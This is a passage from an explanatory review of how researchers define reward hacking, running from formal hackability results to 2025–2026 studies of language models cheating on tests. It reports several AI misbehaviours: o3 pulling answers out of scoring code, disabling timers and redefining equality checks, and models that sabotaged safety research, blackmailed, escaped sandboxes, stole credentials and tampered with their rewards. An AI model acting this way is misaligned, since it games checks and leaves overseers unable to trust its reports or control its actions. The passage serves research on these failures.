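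If "misspecified" means that the proxy and the true reward rank some policies differently, the theorem implies that every misspecified proxy is hackable unless it is constant. "Misspecified" and "hackable" then describe nearly the same reward functions. This is the best formal support for the view that reward hacking is reward misspecification under another name.

Some researchers merge reward hacking with reward misspecification. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines reward hacking as the proxy giving some action in some state a much higher reward than the true reward does, regardless of how any agent behaves. Under this definition, adding 1,000 to every reward would count as reward hacking for every action in every state, even though it doesn't change how policies rank in a task that never ends. Skalse and Abate note that adding a constant is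 a special case of potential-based shaping.

Skalse and colleagues don't conclude that the terms coincide. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Whether a pair of reward functions is hackable depends on the two functions and the possible policies. Hacking happens only if training leads an agent from a better policy to a worse one, and their definition makes no assumption about the route training takes. They add that people had so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

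The experiment supports them. The theorem covers only finite environments, and some of those in Pan and colleagues' experiment are continuous. If the theorem also holds for continuous environments, all nine proxies were hackable, but larger networks lowered the true reward in only five cases. As with Knox and colleagues' driving rewards, a flaw did not always lead to an exploit.

Skalse and colleagues also say that their definition is "arguably too strict". It treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy score and a very high true score makes the pair hackable, even if training would never produce that policy. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest ignoring small disagreements between the rewards, or weighting each disagreement by how likely it is to arise in training.

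*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* takes up the first suggestion for a related problem, in which agents train in an inaccurate simulator. The strict result is equally negative. Over all stationary policies, a simulator that ranks policies differently from the real environment is exploitable, leaving aside cases where all policies score the same. But the possible harm is bounded. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are off by at most 0.001. With a discount factor of 0.9, each policy's return in the simulator differs from its real return by at most about 0.1, out of a maximum of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound rises to about 10 out of 100, because errors add up over a longer future.

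### Comparing with a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition that applies to what a trained agent does. They object that an unhackable proxy has to be a multiple of the true reward, a requirement they consider too strict. (This leaves out potential-based shaping, but the objection still holds.) They also want to exclude absurd proxies, such as the exact negative of the true reward. An agent trained on that proxy will do terribly, but nobody would say it had hacked a reasonable measure.

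The definition starts from a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

The highway merge fits this definition well. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. The 2022 experiment found a negative correlation because it sampled the trained agents' driving instead. An agent optimized for speed blocks the on-ramp, and in Laidlaw and colleagues' runs its true reward was about 25 times as bad as the human-like base policy's. The definition also matched the other four cases they tried. They mostly chose environments already known for reward hacking, so the match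 shows that the definition fits common usage, not that hacking is frequent.

In the glucose simulator, they made the patient's health the true reward and used a proxy that gave weight to saving money, roughly the reverse of what Pan and colleagues had done. Swapping the true and proxy rewards doesn't affect whether the pair is hackable, but it determines which agent has done something wrong.

The definition also leads to a method of prevention. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for a proxy with correlation r,

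gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)D))

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. D measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the base policy's. With r = 0.9 and D = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63. With D = 10, the lower bound for the same proxy gain is −0.42, so the true reward may have fallen. Agents penalized for this kind of departure while training on the proxy beat the base policy on true reward in all five environments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 definition and uses it in a guarantee of its own.

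The definition's weak point is the choice of base policy, which can determine whether the same behaviour counts as reward hacking. In the cleaning robot example, an agent optimized for the proxy [1, 1, 0] may clean the attic and bedroom and skip the kitchen, for a true reward of 2. If the base policy cleans each room half the time, its true reward averages 1.5, so the agent has improved on it. If the base policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans each of the other rooms 60 per cent of the time, it averages 2.2, so the agent is reward hacking.

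Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make this objection in general terms, arguing that an agent can do worse than a good reference policy without doing harm. They add that one cannot tell from a pair being hackable whether the resulting policy is beneficial or disastrous. They would compare the agent with what happens if nobody deploys it, and judge a loss by how far it lowers value towards that of a world that bears no relation to human preferences. If nobody would clean the house without the robot, a robot that skips the kitchen still leaves the owner with two more clean rooms.

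## 2025 to 2026: language models that cheat on tasks, and the dispute over what to call it

The 2022 and 2024 definitions concern agents that train on a proxy reward. By 2025 many researchers also called it reward hacking when a language model cheated on a task described in its prompt, even though nobody was training the model or giving it any reward at the time.

### Cheating in a test

METR, a research organisation, tests AI models on programming and research tasks. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's model o3 handled some of them. One task asked for a fast program for a graphics chip, and METR's scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer inside the running scoring code and returned it. The program also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so it appeared to take almost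 no time. In another case, o3 redefined the test for equality so that every comparison with the right answer came out true.

METR found cheating in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on a set of tasks called HCAST and in about 30 per cent of its runs on another set, RE-Bench, possibly because o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks. METR thinks it may have missed many cases, because its two ways of finding suspicious runs each missed cheating that the other caught.

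METR also noted that o3 could often tell that it was cheating, whereas the older agent that drove the racing boat in circles had no concept of a race. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics program was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. On another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences, though METR admits that o3 may have recognized the scenario as contrived.

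METR explains in a footnote that it follows common usage in calling o3's cheating reward hacking, although the model "doesn't receive any reward corresponding to its scores". METR thinks o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn reward, and then did the same on similar tasks. This is plausible, but the tests only show how o3 behaves after training, not how it learned to cheat.

### Two meanings

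*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates two phenomena that share the name. "Misspecified-reward exploitation" is reward hacking in the strict sense, and nobody can diagnose it from behaviour alone, because it depends on which reward the model trained on. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task given in words. The proxy is a measure that the model knows about, such as a set of tests, but may never have trained on.

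Exploitation and task gaming often coincide, as when a model trains on coding problems with weak tests and learns to pass the tests without solving the problems. Sycophancy is an example of exploitation without task gaming. If a reward learned from people's preferences favours flattery more than the developers intended, the model learns to flatter. When a user then asks the model what it thinks of a poem, it may flatter the user, but there is no test for it to cheat on.

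Task gaming without a faulty reward is harder to demonstrate, because outsiders rarely know what rewards a commercial model was trained on. The post mentions speculation that sound rewards taught these models to be persistent, which led them to cheat on tasks they could not otherwise finish. Nobody has confirmed this for a commercial model, but two groups have deliberately produced cheating without rewarding it.

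### Cheating that no reward taught

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with several test cases each, one of them wrong. The model could pass all the tests only by writing special code for the wrong one, which they counted as a hack. When they told the model to pass the tests even if that meant writing such code, it hacked 28 per cent of the time.

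They then discarded every hack and trained the model on the remaining 146 honest solutions, with the instruction removed. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training. When they trained it on honest solutions but left the instruction in, it hacked less often.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each solution probably explains this. In half of these passages the model mentions the test cases, in about a third it says it intends to pass them, and in a fifth it points out that one is wrong. The final code contained no hacks, but the training also reinforced the thinking about tests that came before it. The same data made GPT-4o hack more. It made GPT-4.1, which already hacked a great deal, hack less, but keeping the instruction in reduced its hacking more.

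The labels ignored the model's reasoning, so whether they were perfect depends on what the true reward covers. If the designers care only about the code, every label was correct. If they also care about the reasoning, they would have had to know in advance which thoughts lead to cheating to label it correctly, and there is a risk of calling a reward misspecified just because the result was bad. Azarbal agreed with commenters that training the model on the code alone would be a valuable test. Azarbal and colleagues think that their mechanism is almost certainly not why commercial models cheat, so the experiment shows only that a faulty reward isn't necessary for cheating.

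In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, generated two large sets of fictional documents. In one set Claude often hacks its rewards, and in the other it never does. The documents discuss reward hacking but don't demonstrate it, and they include no examples of solved tasks. The researchers continued the training of several models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited some kind of cheating, such as writing a favourable review of a phone with known faults.

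| Model | Hacking before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which it never hacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest test model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

These effects are modest, and one of the other models showed no increase. Some of the criteria were vague, such as whether an answer used pretentious language. Blatant cheating stayed very rare. After further training that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model that had read about hacking tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09 per cent of coding problems, compared with 0.02 per cent for a model that had read neither set. More realistic training afterwards reduced this to about zero, but slight increases in milder kinds of hacking remained.

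A model can also learn to cheat by imitation. In *Countdown-Code*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models can learn to manipulate tests when a small fraction of the worked examples they train on contain test manipulation. A model that learns this way has not itself exploited a faulty reward, although whoever wrote the examples may have.

### Cheating that faulty rewards taught

Faulty rewards may still matter, and there is stronger evidence that they teach cheating. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. The models learned to cheat, and some went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result in *Shallow Beliefs* with Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by ending the program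 before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected answers. The prompt hinted at these tricks.

In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end of training. It also behaved worse on unrelated tests, including one where it could blackmail someone to stop a company from installing a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for breaking the rules. In runs where the model never learned to cheat, its behavior on these tests did not worsen. As a control, Jose and Stastny also trained models on a version of the problems with the loopholes closed, and these models scored lower on misalignment than the ones that cheated.

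The faulty reward did not settle everything, however. Jose and Stastny repeated the training with a line in the prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about as well on the unrelated tests as models that had never cheated. The proxy reward and the exploit were the same in both versions, so the difference must lie in what the model learned about cheating. (Another group, Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from such prompts on the models they tried.)

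Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, did something similar on a much larger scale. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. This behaviour comes much closer to real reward tampering than the cases on Krakovna's list, though the attacks were simulated and the designers had deliberately left the loopholes open.

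The evidence for METR's explanation is good, though other explanations are possible. Faulty rewards can produce cheating in nearly every run, while exposure to documents about cheating changed the rate by a few percentage points.

### The argument over the word

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to the wider usage. According to *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, he holds that o3's lying and cheating are not reward hacking. The case for this view is strong. The racing boat received a high reward for going in circles, and Feldt's aircraft software got a perfect fitness score, but no reward goes up when a model in everyday use deletes a failing test from someone's program.

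The term "specification gaming" is also flawed. It implies that the model has followed the literal wording of its objective, but a model that cheats when the prompt says not to has violated that wording. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* compared five models on tasks that included a chess game, and o3 cheated by far the most, often after instructions not to. The magazine Futurism, in *Rogue's Gallery*, explains reward hacking as using loopholes to complete an assignment "in a literal sense", but its example is an agent whose programmer had told it not to cheat.

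Researchers who defend the wider usage say that the specification is the code that computes the score, not the wording of the prompt. Someone who watches a model fool their coding test can see what has happened without asking whether anyone will later train on the score. Krakovna's own list supports them, since an example later added to it comes from a METR test in which an earlier OpenAI model, asked to speed up a program for training another model, faked the training by adding random noise to a copy. This answer works well for tests that produce a score, but less well when a user just asks for help with a program and nobody scores the result.

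It is also a better defence of "specification gaming" than of "reward hacking", because the word "reward" suggests a cause. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* recommends keeping that term for the exploitation of a training reward, partly because the remedies differ. Developers can repair a faulty reward that taught a model to cheat, but that will not be enough if the habit came from documents or from a general tendency to push to finish tasks. The recommendation has not settled usage. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies the term to the exploitation of user ratings, benchmark scores and unit tests alike.

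Alex Turner, who co-authored the perfect-labels experiment, has a different worry about the word. In 2022 Turner argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a trained system need not be trying to get reward. On this view, a model that hard-codes the answers to tests has learned to finish tasks in ways its users didn't intend, which doesn't show that it is trying to get reward. Turner counts the perfect-labels result as a success for this view. A commenter disputed how new this was, replying that researchers had widely discussed policies that earn high reward for the wrong reasons well before 2022.

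### Models that look for the reward

The best-known idea of this kind is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the agent learns a wrong goal that earned the same reward in training. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin that is always at the right-hand end of a level may learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

One wrong goal a model could have is reward itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader (whatever scores its answers) rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves like one that shares the developers' aims as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

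Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed by training them on fictional documents. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. A second copy's documents swap these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its grader prefers, the model is following the grader over the users. The documents had to describe both preferences because a model trained only on the grader's might treat it as the users' preference too.

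They applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. The versions differed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either of them against a fictional European law.

They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then giving it a task it could finish only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other set the two preferences are swapped.

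| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a safety report, showed a similar pattern. The trend was weaker on some of the coding tasks, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one side. They did check the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

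*Confusion around the term reward hacking* had said that nobody had yet observed a reward seeker. If someone did, it said, the paper's two categories would nearly merge, because such a model would treat training itself as a task to cheat on. The o3 results are evidence of a growing tendency toward reward seeking in versions of the model that OpenAI had not yet given safety training.

Faulty rewards probably encourage the tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack its rewards. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For a weaker reward hacker based on the model Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The o3 comparison is weaker evidence about the cause, because the late version had more training of every kind, which may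 have included both good and faulty rewards.

But "reward misspecification" cannot describe the tendency itself. If a grader is exactly right on every training task, the proxy reward matches the true reward throughout training, and a reward-seeking model earns just as much as one that shares the developers' aims. The two models behave differently only when the reward-seeking one believes that the grader rewards something else, or that there is no grader. In a blog post about the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues likewise warn that a model trained with a perfect grader could go wrong where nobody is grading it.

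Someone who prefers the older term could answer that a reward covering only the training tasks is incomplete and therefore misspecified. But then every reward that developers can train on would be misspecified, since no training set includes every situation a model will meet. The same reward could also produce either model, so developers could not tell which one they had from knowing that the reward was misspecified.
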